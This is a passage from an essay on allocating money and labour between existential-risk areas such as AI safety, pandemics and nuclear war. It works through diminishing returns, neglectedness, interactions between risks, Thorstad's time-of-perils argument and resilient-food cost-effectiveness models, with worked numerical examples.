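With logarithmic returns, the marginal values are equal when k/x is the same in both areas, so each area's share of the money should be proportional to its k. A and B spend $210 million between them, and their k values are 100 and 10. The best division is about $190.9 million for A and $19.1 million for B, where an extra million would do 0.52 units of good in either. Moving $9.1 million from A to B adds 6.5 units in B and removes 4.7 in A, for a net gain of 1.8.

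Suppose instead that A and B keep what they have and a new funder arrives with $10 million. All of it should go to B, where it would do 6.9 units of good (10 × ln 2), against 4.9 in A. That would bring the budgets to $200 million for A and $20 million for B, the ten-to-one ratio that is optimal given the k values. After that, A should get ten dollars for every dollar that goes to B. Before the grant, then, B is the better use of the next dollar even though A should have most of the money, and people who each hear only one of these claims can easily think they disagree.

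*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa, 2022) opens with an argument of this kind between two characters. One thinks cause A is 300 times larger than cause B. The other replies that A might be 100 times less tractable, in which case B should get a third as much money as A. Kwa illustrates such a gap in scale with Toby Ord's rough estimate of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war in the next century and the roughly 30% that many AI alignment researchers gave for advanced AI.

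Kwa thinks the reply claims too much. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times its present resources, to get that 10% solved. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after one doubling, and problems that easy are rare. So most problems people analyse should lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. This is a useful check on dismissing a huge problem as hopeless, but it assumes that someone has a way to begin. Kwa's own exception is teleportation, which physicists don't work on because they have no plan of attack. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether anyone has a plan of attack for controlling a superintelligence.

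### Adding the displacement rate

So far a dollar for B has left A's budget alone. If the displacement rate is d, then for a small change

net value = marginal value of B − d × marginal value of A

With marginal values of 1 and 0.5 per million, the results are:

| Displacement rate | Net value of $1 million more for B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.1 |

Even when B's gain comes entirely out of A's budget, the transfer still does half a unit of net good per million dollars. Raising money for B does harm only if A loses more than $2 for every dollar B gains, because an extra dollar does twice as much good at B. Raising money for A has a net value of 0.5 − d per million, where d is the number of dollars B loses for each dollar A gains. The campaign therefore does harm if it takes more than 50 cents from B for every dollar it brings in, and at full displacement the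 net loss is half a unit per million.

If the two budgets already stand at $190.9 million and $19.1 million, another million does 0.52 units of good in either field, so moving a million from one to the other gains nothing. If only $200,000 of a new million is drawn from the other field (a rate of 0.2), the net gain is still 0.42 units, because the remaining $800,000 is new to both fields.

If part of B's money comes from the opera house, a careful funder would add a term to the formula for the opera's loss. The funder would also account for how success against one risk can change the value of reducing another, because the formula treats the two curves as independent.

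### One cause or several

The economist Steven Landsburg started a long argument when he told *Slate* readers to send all their donations to a single charity (*Giving your all*, 1997). He argued that someone who gives $100 to CARE today has judged CARE the worthiest recipient. Giving $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow would make sense only if the first gift had substantially reduced world hunger, and it hasn't. Hardly anyone would switch to cancer because a stranger had just given $100 to CARE, so Landsburg saw no reason for donors to switch because of their own $100.

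*The one charity theorem* proves that a donor with a small fixed sum to divide does best by giving all of it to the charity with the highest value per dollar. Over a small enough range, any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so each charity's value per dollar is effectively constant. In the example, a gift of $1,000 lowers charity B's marginal value from 1 to 0.9999, while charity A's is 0.5, so no gift the donor can afford would make A the better choice.

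By the same reasoning, a funder with $32 million should divide it between the two areas. The combined budgets would come to $242 million, and the best split is $220 million for A and $22 million for B, so the funder should give $20 million to A and $12 million to B. Most of the new money goes to A, even though A started with the lower marginal value, because B is small and its marginal value falls quickly as its budget grows.

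In *On giving to charity*, a published reply to Landsburg, Salmon argued against the assumption that a donor has a fixed sum to give. He wrote that most people find it easier to give $50 to each of three charities than $150 to one. He also imagined giving his whole $1,000 for the year to cancer research in January, and then an earthquake in Honduras leaving people starving. If charitable giving were zero-sum, he could send nothing to Honduras, but he wrote that he would find another $500.

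Landsburg could reply to the earthquake example that the extra $500 should also go wherever it does the most good, which is now Honduras. The point about habits is a stronger objection. Suppose a donor would give $100 if she gave only to the best charity, but $150 if she split it equally among three. If the charities' values per dollar are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, both options do equal good. If the values are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, splitting does 30% more good. Landsburg's theorem is about dividing a fixed sum, so donors can't use it to work out whether splitting their donations would change how much they give.

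Landsburg suspected that people who spread their gifts among several charities care more about their own satisfaction than about the recipients. The two motives are hard to separate, because people who give to feel better about themselves will feel better only if they believe the gift improves the world (passage posted by Econlib, 2008).

Donors also often spread their gifts because they are unsure which charity is best. Investors hold many shares because a loss would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that donors shouldn't apply this attitude to other people's welfare and should maximise expected welfare instead. He accepts that there are good reasons to divide gifts in realistic cases, but thinks the most persuasive ones apply to large grant-making institutions. A funder may also divide its money between moral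 outlooks it can't rank, but that needs a separate argument.

Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, argues that even a big foundation should concentrate on a few causes, because returns in the best ones are unlikely to diminish fast enough to justify moving on. If returns are logarithmic, the amount a donor can give before moving on depends on how far ahead the best cause is. If an extra dollar in a field that spends $10 million does a hundred times as much good as in the next best field, the first field's budget has to reach $1 billion before the two are equal, and few foundations could fund that increase. If the extra dollar does only twice as much good, another $10 million is enough.

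Landsburg's rule also looks strange if everybody follows it, since the second-best cause would get nothing. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* answers that donors would fill the best charity's funding gap, then the next charity's, and so on, so as a group they would support several. That works if each donor can see what earlier donors have given. Suppose 20,000 people each decide on the same evening to give $1,000 to B. Its budget jumps to $30 million and its marginal value drops to 0.33, below A's. The best use of the $20 million would have been about $9 million for A and $11 million for B. No donor could have noticed a mistake in their own decision, but a fund that pooled the gifts and tracked the total would avoid the problem.

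### When another funder fills the gap

The net-value formula counts the dollars that B gains, and a gift of $1 million may raise B's budget by less than that. Suppose another funder sees the gift and withdraws $600,000 that it had meant for B. B gains only $400,000, and the gift's total effect depends on what happens to the other $600,000. If the funder gives that money to A, the gift does 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 units of good. If the funder wastes it, the total is 0.4 units. If the funder spends it on an opportunity worth 1.5 units per million, the total is 1.3 units, which is more than the 1 unit the gift would have done if the funder had left its money in B.

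Cotton-Barratt includes this effect in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014). He multiplies freed money by a factor for how well its owner will use it, and gives 0.8 as an example for funders who might otherwise have paid for a malaria vaccine. For most problems worth working on, he expects this adjustment to change the estimate by no more than a factor of two. For simplicity, he assumes that other funders don't react until the problem is solved, but he says early work could attract money by showing that an area is promising, or put funders off by using up the best opportunities.

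His model values research by how much sooner the answer arrives, since someone else would usually find it later. For nuclear fusion he takes annual spending of $5 billion, annual benefits of $1,000 billion, and an even chance of success by the time the world has spent a hundred times as much as it has so far. The expected benefit is then the probability times the annual benefit, divided by annual spending and by the logarithm of 100:

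0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6) ≈ 22

or about $22 for each dollar spent.

This model fits existential risk only in part. If the danger is steady, say 0.5% a year until someone finds a defence, then finding it a year sooner avoids a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which the model can count as the annual benefit. But if the danger arrives with a particular invention, a defence may prevent catastrophe if it is ready even a day before the invention, and is useless if it comes a year after. In that case, a funder who will fill the gap in five years is no substitute for one who will fill it now.

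### Choosing a job

The same ratios work for labour, but the answers can differ from those for money. When a field can be measured in both dollars and staff, 80,000 Hours recommends scoring its neglectedness by whichever measure makes it look more crowded. That is sensible for a donor, but it could mislead a biologist, because a field with $10 billion and only a thousand researchers may be short of people with her skills.

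Unlike dollars, people are also better at some things than others. 80,000 Hours suggests that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median worker. If that is even roughly right, a person's fit for a job can outweigh a twofold difference between causes, such as the one between A and B.

Suppose Ana would do 10 units of good by working on pandemics or 12 by working on AI, and Ben would do 4 or 9. Each field needs one person. Ana is better than Ben at both jobs and better at AI than at pandemics, but she should take the pandemic job. With Ana on pandemics and Ben on AI, the total is 10 + 9 = 19, and if they swap, it is 12 + 4 = 16. Ana gives up 2 units by working on pandemics instead of AI, while Ben would give up 5. Economists call this principle comparative advantage. People should do the work in which they give up least, even if they are better at other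 work.

Ana would produce 2 more units in AI safety than in pandemic work. But if she takes the AI job, Ben is left with one that suits him badly, and together they produce 3 units less than if they swapped jobs. This assumes that each field has one opening. If AI safety could employ both of them at full value, they would produce 21 units there and should leave pandemics to someone else. Ana also has to know about Ben to take his output into account. Job applicants usually know little about who else is applying, so an employer or adviser who sees many candidates can compare the options better.

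80,000 Hours recommends a "portfolio approach" for groups that coordinate. Members first ask how the whole group should divide its effort among the problems, and then where each of them has a comparative advantage. So someone may work on pandemics without thinking that pandemics are the most pressing problem.

### Thresholds and increasing returns

Some projects achieve little until spending is large, whereas on a logarithmic curve the first dollars do the most good. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. One reader of Kwa's essay observed that raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a difference.

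The equal-marginal-value rule can fail badly when returns are increasing. Suppose two laboratories each need $10 million to open and would each do 50 units of good. A funder who gives $5 million to each has equalised their marginal values, since another dollar would achieve nothing at either, but neither laboratory can open and the money is wasted. Giving all $10 million to one laboratory would do 50 units of good, so the funder has to compare the total good each way of dividing the money would do.

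This is less of a problem for small donors, because they seldom know where the threshold is. If a laboratory's remaining gap could be anything up to $10 million, a $1,000 gift has about a 1-in-10,000 chance of closing it. Its expected value is then 0.005 units, the same per dollar as paying for the entire laboratory.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* points out that the three-ratio formula is an instance of the chain rule in calculus, so it holds for a curve of any shape, including one with set-up costs. This is correct, but it doesn't justify the habit of preferring neglected causes, as MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) show in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. When returns are linear, the thousandth worker achieves as much as the first. The neglectedness term still falls as workers join, but the tractability term rises to cancel it out,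 so a low headcount is no reason to join.

One proposal is to replace neglectedness with leverage, which compares progress at the current margin with the average over the whole problem. If solving a problem will take $100 million in all, the average is 1% per million. If the next million would solve 3% of the problem, the leverage is 3. If returns are linear, leverage is always 1. Leverage shows whether easy gains remain, which is what people want to know when they ask about neglect, but calculating it requires an estimate of the total cost of solving the problem. Nobody has a good estimate for nuclear war or AI.

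### Is neglect a good sign?

A field may also be small because it warrants little funding. If all other funders shared one's values and knew what they were doing, they would have moved money to wherever it did the most good until marginal values were equal everywhere. In the example, such funders would have given A $190.9 million and B $19.1 million. B would look ten times as neglected, but the next dollar would do no more good there than in A. Areas with no funding would be the worst places to give, since funders would have passed them over for that reason.

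80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good proxy only if others neglect the area for bad reasons. It thinks they often do, chiefly because most people place little value on future generations. This is plausible for existential risk, where most of the people who would benefit don't exist yet and can't vote or donate. It is less plausible when comparing two risks that the same handful of foundations have studied for years. If such a foundation gives less to pandemics than to AI, its staff may have misjudged, or they may know that the good pandemic projects are already funded.

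Sometimes a neglected field has no organisation ready to take donations. Another reader of Kwa's essay looked into donating to adaptation to extreme heat, where spending was close to zero, but gave up on finding an organisation to fund. Someone may need to start one before donations can help.

### Where a problem begins and ends

Estimates also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary around a problem. Vaintrob (2025), in *ITN 201*, calls one way to exploit this the "cause-stuffing pump". An analyst could redefine a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes another 100,000 in a war zone who are extremely hard to reach. Importance would rise about a thousandfold, but spending would hardly change because nobody was reaching those people. If the analyst then applied Kwa's rule of thumb and cut tractability by no more than a hundredfold, the project would appear ten times better,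 though the next dollar would still vaccinate the same people. Few analysts would do this on purpose, but Vaintrob worries that broad aims such as preparing for an explosion in machine intelligence include vast problems that nobody knows how to work on, which inflate the estimate in the same way.

A more common error is to define the problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting its resources. Suppose B is pandemic prevention, and the $10 million counted for it is only what charities concerned with existential risk spend. If health ministries spend another $90 million on work that is just as useful, the true total is $100 million and B's marginal value is 10/100 = 0.1. A, at 0.5, is now the better choice by a factor of five. 80,000 Hours prefers to count only the direct $10 million and correct for the rest under tractability. This gives the same answer if the analyst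 remembers to make the correction. Doubling the direct spending would raise the true total by only 10%, so the tractability figure should be ten times lower.

### How far to trust the numbers

Uncertainty about k is not in itself a reason to favor an area less. If B's k is equally likely to be 1 or 19, its average is 10, and the expected value of another million is still 1. But the uncertainty does make it worth learning more about k. A funder who gives $10 million to B can expect 6.9 units of good. If the funder first spends $2 million on a study that reveals the true k, then gives the remaining $8 million to whichever of A or B would do more good with it, the expected total is 7.5 units. Few studies of existential risk could determine k so precisely, but the example shows how much a partial answer might be worth.

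Errors in the inputs are a more serious problem, because the formula multiplies them. If each of the three inputs could be off by a factor of three, the product could be off by a factor of 27. Vaintrob warns that such estimates easily become "conclusion-laundering", in which authors put their opinions into a formula and the output looks like a result. She recommends changing the inputs to see whether the answer holds, and checking it with a quite different method, such as estimating what a particular project would achieve.

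80,000 Hours treats a gap of 3 points or less on its scale, a factor of about 30, as a close call. Its scores imply that some problems differ by a factor of 10,000, but it says it doesn't believe the real differences are that large. By the 3-point standard, B's twofold lead over A, which is worth 0.6 of a point, would be far too small to act on with confidence. The framework is better at finding thousandfold differences in how promising causes are than at ranking two serious existential risks that already have specialists and funders.

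## How reducing one risk changes the value of reducing another

Humanity has to survive every existential risk, so preventing a fatal pandemic achieves much less if AI then ends humanity anyway. The calculations so far left this out. They gave each area its own curve, so a dollar spent on pandemics did the same good whatever happened in AI safety.

### Two independent risks

Let a be the probability that AI ends humanity this century and b the probability that a pandemic does. Suppose for now that the two are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. The probability of surviving both is

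S = (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose the risk from AI, a, is 10% and the risk from a pandemic, b, is 2%. The chance of surviving both, S, is then 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2%. Cutting a to 9% raises S to 89.18%, a gain of 0.98 percentage points. If b is 50% instead, the same cut raises S from 45% to 45.5%, a gain of only half a point, because in half the cases where the work prevents an AI catastrophe, a pandemic kills everyone anyway.

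Work on two existential risks can compete for the same money and still be complementary, meaning that each effort is worth more if the other succeeds. Suppose the risks are independent and each is 50%. Eliminating one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Eliminating the other as well adds another 50 points. A pandemic researcher therefore has a professional reason to hope that AI safety work succeeds, even when it wins a grant she wanted, because its success would make her own work more valuable.

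If the risks are small, reducing one only modestly raises the value of reducing another. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) put existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 6 in total. If these risks were independent, those other than AI would total about 7.4%. With those eliminated, each percentage point cut from AI risk would add 1 percentage point to the chance of survival instead of 0.926, an increase of 8%. That is small compared with the error in guesses about how tractable a problem is, which can easily be off by a factor of three.

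### Where a small budget should go

Let s₁ and s₂ be the chances of surviving the two risks, and S = s₁ × s₂ the chance of surviving both. If a project raises s₁ by a small amount Δs₁, then S rises by Δs₁ × s₂, which equals S × (Δs₁ / s₁). Since S is the same for every project under comparison, a small budget should go to the project that raises the chance of surviving its target risk by the largest proportion per dollar.

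Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two grave threats. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the first chance from 4% to 9% increases overall survival to 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%.

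They also work out how to divide a larger budget when each dollar adds a constant number of percentage points to the chance of surviving a risk. The first money goes to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to points gained per dollar. Once spending raises that ratio to the next lowest, the two risks share the money. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 50% and 60%, and $100 million would add 20 points to either. The best division is $75 million for the first and $25 million for the second, which brings both to 65% and overall survival to 42.25%. Splitting a budget can therefore be best even without diminishing returns, though this division is only slightly better than an equal split or giving everything to the first risk, either of which would achieve 42%.

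Ord's rule for the world's whole portfolio looks different. Where risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, he would fund each one "in proportion to its contribution to total risk" (quoted in *A Critique of The Precipice*). The difference comes mostly from what "equally tractable" means. Suppose AI risk is 10% and pandemic risk is 2%. If $10 million removes one percentage point from either risk, spending it on AI raises the chance of survival only slightly more than spending it on pandemics, by 0.98 points rather than 0.90. If instead the same percentage increase in spending removes a tenth of either risk, the gains are 0.98 points for AI and 0.18 for pandemics. With logarithmic returns, AI should then receive about 5.4 times as much money in total.

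The plain ratio of a 10% risk to a 2% risk is 5. The exact comparison uses odds, a/(1 − a) against b/(1 − b), which gives 5.4, and the two measures diverge as the risks grow. The *Critique* calls eliminating a 1 in 6 risk from AI at least 17,000 times as valuable as eliminating a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids, while the ratio of the odds is 20,000. Its more important criticism, which seems right, is that Ord made hardly any effort to estimate tractability, although he accepted that it is a key part of setting priorities. A tenfold difference in tractability would matter far more than the gap between 5 and 5.4.

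Most people don't follow the survival rule by instinct. Elga and colleagues asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks, and analysed the answers of the 2,072 who passed an attention check. Participants gave more to risks that money could reduce easily, as they should have, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. Showing them how much the full budget would multiply each chance of survival did not help. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets instead, each labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the total risk. However, the problems used survival chances between 1% and 99%, and the mistake would do much less harm if every real risk is below 10%.

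### Shared causes and chain reactions

One war could both lead to a nuclear exchange and release an engineered pathogen, so treating the two risks as independent is a simplification. When two catastrophes would happen together, preventing only one may save nobody, because the other would still happen. In the table below, each risk stays at 10% and only the chance that they coincide changes.

| How often the risks coincide | Survival now | Gain from eliminating one | Further gain from eliminating the other |
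|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 10 points | 10 points |
| As often as chance would have it | 81% | 9 points | 10 points |
| Always | 90% | 0 points | 10 points |

In the bottom row, the two efforts are extreme complements. A funder who can afford only one of them should instead look for a way to prevent the war, which would gain all 10 points.

The result reverses when one disaster can lead to another. The two efforts are then substitutes, meaning that each is worth less if the other succeeds. Suppose that a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would leave survivors, but that there is a 20% chance that a pandemic would then kill them all. Without a war, the chance that a pandemic kills everyone is 1%. The total risk of extinction is 2.9% (0.1 × 20% plus 0.9 × 1%). Preventing the war would remove 1.9 percentage points, and vaccines that halved the pandemic risk in both cases would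 remove 1.45. With the vaccines already in place, preventing the war would remove only 0.95 points, because the vaccines would already have halved the pandemic risk that war adds.

So it matters how two risks are connected. If they share a cause, the value of work on one depends more on work on the other. When one risk leads to the other in a chain, people have two chances to stop the same disaster, so two funders who each pay to break a different link may both overestimate how much they add.

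### Existential risk factors

An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves humanity less able to respond to one, though it may not threaten humanity's future by itself. The term is Ord's, and the usual example is war between great powers, which could push governments to develop or use weapons they would have avoided in peacetime.

One can measure a factor by how far total risk would fall without it. Suppose AI risk is still 10% and pandemic risk 2%, and there is a 20% chance of a great-power war this century. The AI risk is 8% without a war and 18% with one, and the pandemic risk is 1% without a war and 6% with one, which average out to the original 10% and 2%. If the two risks are otherwise independent, ruling out the war would raise the chance of survival by about 2.8 points, from 88.3% to 91.1%. Eliminating pandemic risk entirely would raise it by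 only 1.7 points, even though a pandemic could end humanity by itself and the war could not.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that present-day AI may be a factor of this kind. They ask how less capable systems could raise the risk from other sources, leaving aside the possibility that a future system escapes human control. For example, governments that believe they are in an AI race may skimp on safety, invest in autonomous weapons and find it harder to cooperate, even on problems unrelated to AI. A cold war over AI could make armed conflict more likely and divert resources from work on other existential risks. In that case, AI would compete with pandemic prevention for money and also make pandemics harder to prevent.

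They also discuss how AI gives power to companies and gives states more power over citizens. When Australia proposed in February 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Companies that can put this much pressure on a government may be hard to regulate. Facial recognition and predictive policing let a state learn more about its people and control them more closely. This matters for existential risk because the definition covers a dystopia from which humanity could never recover, as well as extinction.

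Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these pathways as plausible but do not assign them probabilities. They also accept that AI could help humanity deal with existential risks, but do not try to work out the net effect. Their account therefore can't show that regulating present AI is a better use of money than pandemic research. But it weakens the usual division between AI's present harms and extinction risk, since a treaty that slowed an arms race could reduce both.

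### Work that serves several areas

Some projects reduce several risks directly. Nuclear war, a supervolcano and an asteroid impact could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way to feed people without normal farming would help after any of them. A direct line between two governments lets leaders ask whether a missile launch was an accident, and they could also use it to warn each other about an escaped pathogen or an AI system attacking computer networks.

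Funders who specialise in one risk are likely to undervalue work that reduces several. Suppose that a $10 million food programme would cut extinction risk from nuclear war by 0.3 points and from volcanoes by 0.1 points. A nuclear funder has another project that would cut nuclear risk by 0.35 points, and a volcano funder has one that would cut volcanic risk by 0.15 points. Each funder turns the food programme down, although its total benefit of 0.4 points is larger than either alternative's. The two funders could solve this problem by agreeing to share the cost.

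Adding 0.3 and 0.1 is legitimate here because the programme saves different worlds in the two cases. Where the same disaster appears under two headings, adding the benefits would count them twice. In the case where two 10% risks always coincide, suppose that a direct line between governments prevents the war that causes both. Nuclear specialists could credit it with removing a 10% risk, and so could pandemic specialists. Together they would claim 20 points, but the chance of survival rises only from 90% to 100%. The safe method is to estimate the overall chance of survival with and without the project and take the difference.

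Shared work also makes the displacement rate harder to measure. If a pandemic foundation moves $1 million from vaccine research to the direct line, it spends $1 million less on work that addresses only pandemics. Counting the line as nuclear spending would give a displacement rate of 1, even though some of that money still protects people against pandemics.

### When lowering one risk raises another

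Protection against one danger sometimes creates another, which policy analysts call a risk-risk trade-off. Asteroid defence is an example. Stockpiling food would help people survive an impact, but full protection would require a way to deflect large asteroids. Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward* that Ord and others who think existential risk is high nevertheless oppose research on deflection. A technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and mining companies and armed forces would have their own uses for it.

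Eliminating a tiny risk makes humanity safer only if doing so adds even less risk. Deflection technology that eliminated a 1 in 100,000 risk from asteroids would still make humanity less safe if its own risk of accident or misuse were greater than 1 in 100,000. A programme aimed at a 1 in 10 risk could have much larger side effects and still be worthwhile.

The same problem can arise closer to the main risk areas. Research on dangerous pathogens may speed up vaccines, but a laboratory accident could start the outbreak the vaccines were meant to stop. A global authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system might also be strong enough to impose a permanent tyranny. Safer laboratories and limits on the authority's powers might remove most of the danger, so neither example shows that the work should stop.

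Here work on one risk does come at the expense of another, but not because money is scarce. If a new donor pays for the deflection research with money that would otherwise have bought a yacht, the displacement rate is zero, but the extra danger is just as large. Increasing the total budget doesn't help either.

### Would safe AI solve the other risks?

Some supporters of AI safety claim that the opposite happens and that success in their field would also deal with the other risks. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) respond to critics who want to put other problems first. They argue that we don't have to choose, because building safe machines offers a way to solve many of those problems too, perhaps more effectively. For example, an advanced system might design vaccines within days of an outbreak or help governments verify a disarmament treaty.

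An AI system can be safe, in the sense that it does what its owners want, without making the world safe, because its owners might want weapons. Reducing other risks would also require governments to use vaccines and sign treaties, and even a highly intelligent system couldn't guarantee that they would. If advanced AI is coming anyway, safety research changes what kind of AI arrives, and any help with pandemics is an additional benefit. If safety research also makes advanced AI arrive sooner, that benefit has to be weighed against the risks of its earlier arrival.

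The claim depends most on when safe AI arrives. Suppose the 7.4% risk from everything other than AI is spread evenly over the century, and safe AI would end it immediately. If safe AI arrives in 10 years, humanity faces only about 0.8 percentage points of that risk before then. A pandemic defence designed to last all century would lose about nine-tenths of its value, because it would mostly guard against risks that AI had already removed. If safe AI takes 50 years, the defence keeps about half its value. A defence that works only during the next decade loses nothing in either case, because safe AI would arrive too late to prevent the catastrophes that defence guards against.

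The claim therefore supports choosing pandemic work that reduces risk soon. It gives no reason to abandon pandemic work altogether, and it implies that AI safety researchers have a strong interest in humanity surviving until their work is finished.

The same reasoning applies to delaying advanced AI. With AI risk at 10%, waiting another decade would expose humanity to about 0.8 percentage points more of the other risks. On these assumptions, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by more than about 0.7 points. Someone who thinks the other risks are ten times larger would need a reduction of roughly 8 points, and might reasonably want to move faster.

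### Danger in later centuries

All of this takes for granted that surviving the century is worth a great deal. Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is high have less reason to think so than they suppose. He starts from a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r

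which is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%. At 20%, getting to the end of this century is worth 5v, made up of v for the century itself and 4v for what follows. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, improves the odds of getting there by 2 points, and 2% of 5v is 0.1v. At a risk of 2%, the prize is ten times larger, at 50v, but a tenth of the risk is only 0.2 points, so the answer is 0.1v again. In this model, removing a given fraction of the risk is worth the same whether the danger is high or low, and it can never be worth more than one century of human life. Removing a given number of percentage points is worth a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%.

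More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century and the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable but the action cuts the risk by a tenth in every century from now on, it is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

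The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous because technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, and that the risk will fall if they get through the next few centuries. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord therefore wants humanity to reach "existential security" first. Later writers call this view of the risk the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan.

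The hypothesis can restore the case for reducing existential risk, but only in a strong form. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v. It is worth only 2.8v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend heavily on staying alive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

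Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Greater unity among nations might help, but some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's population, so a single actor representing everyone would care about at most twenty times as many people as those countries do. Space settlements would protect against asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars. A better argument, from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less to gain from extra consumption. Thorstad answers that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that governments may not spend money as well as Aschenbrenner's model requires.

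These are good objections to three arguments, but Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period. People who worry about AI are especially likely to rely on this argument. If safe AI is coming this century and would bring the other risks under control, the period could be very short. If it would not control those risks, his objection still mostly holds.

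The value of the future usually doesn't change which risk to work on. If two projects each reduce the risk of extinction only in this century, the value of each is its reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future. A project that adds 0.03 points to the chance of survival is therefore three times as good as one that adds 0.01, whether the future is worth 5 centuries or 1,000. Thorstad's objection lowers the value of both projects, which makes poverty relief look better by comparison.

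The ranking can change when projects have other benefits. Suppose the 0.03-point project concerns AI and does nothing else, while the 0.01-point project concerns pandemics and would also save 3 million people from ordinary outbreaks. If survival is worth only the 8 billion people now alive, the AI project saves 2.4 million lives in expectation and the pandemic project saves 3.8 million. If counting future people makes survival worth 80 billion lives, the AI project saves 24 million and the pandemic project saves 11 million. A funder who accepts Thorstad's objection should therefore pay more attention to disasters that kill millions without ending humanity, and in this example should choose the pandemic project. The ranking can also change if one project keeps working for centuries and the other lasts a decade.

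## Models that compare one existential risk with another

The figures for areas A and B were invented. A few researchers have tried to use real estimates instead. One of the most detailed attempts compares AI safety with a much smaller field, resilient foods. These are foods people could still produce if something blocked the sun, such as mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

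### Food without sunlight

Smoke from a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and by one estimate about 90% of those who survived the war itself would die. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dollar spent preparing resilient foods, which can be produced with little sunlight, would preserve more of humanity's long-term potential than a dollar spent on AI safety. They measured both as a percentage of that potential, so they didn't have to estimate how much the future is worth.

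Nobody knows the inputs precisely, so the model uses a range for each one and runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much the results vary. David Denkenberger chose the inputs for the first version of the model, partly from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and Anders Sandberg chose them for the second.

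To estimate the value of food preparations, the model multiplies the annual chance of a disaster by the number of years the preparations stay useful, the share of humanity's potential the disaster would destroy, and the share of that loss the programme would prevent. It then divides the result by the programme's cost to get the value per dollar. The calculation also covers smaller disasters that cut world harvests by about 10%, such as a regional nuclear war or extreme weather on several continents at once.

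| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |
| Annual chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 30% | 20% |
| Annual chance of a 10% harvest shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Potential lost in such a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |

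Both versions subtract a small amount for moral hazard, the possibility that governments will fear nuclear war less if they know a backup food supply exists.

The two versions give nearly the same probability of nuclear war, but their estimates of how much of the future would be lost differ sixfold for a nuclear war and more than 400-fold for a 10% shortfall. As a result, the smaller disasters account for about half the programme's value in the survey version and about a hundredth in Sandberg's. How well preparation would work is also uncertain. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines a worse case, in which farming fails completely, and concludes that industrial foods might replace it before stocks ran out but that this is by no means guaranteed.

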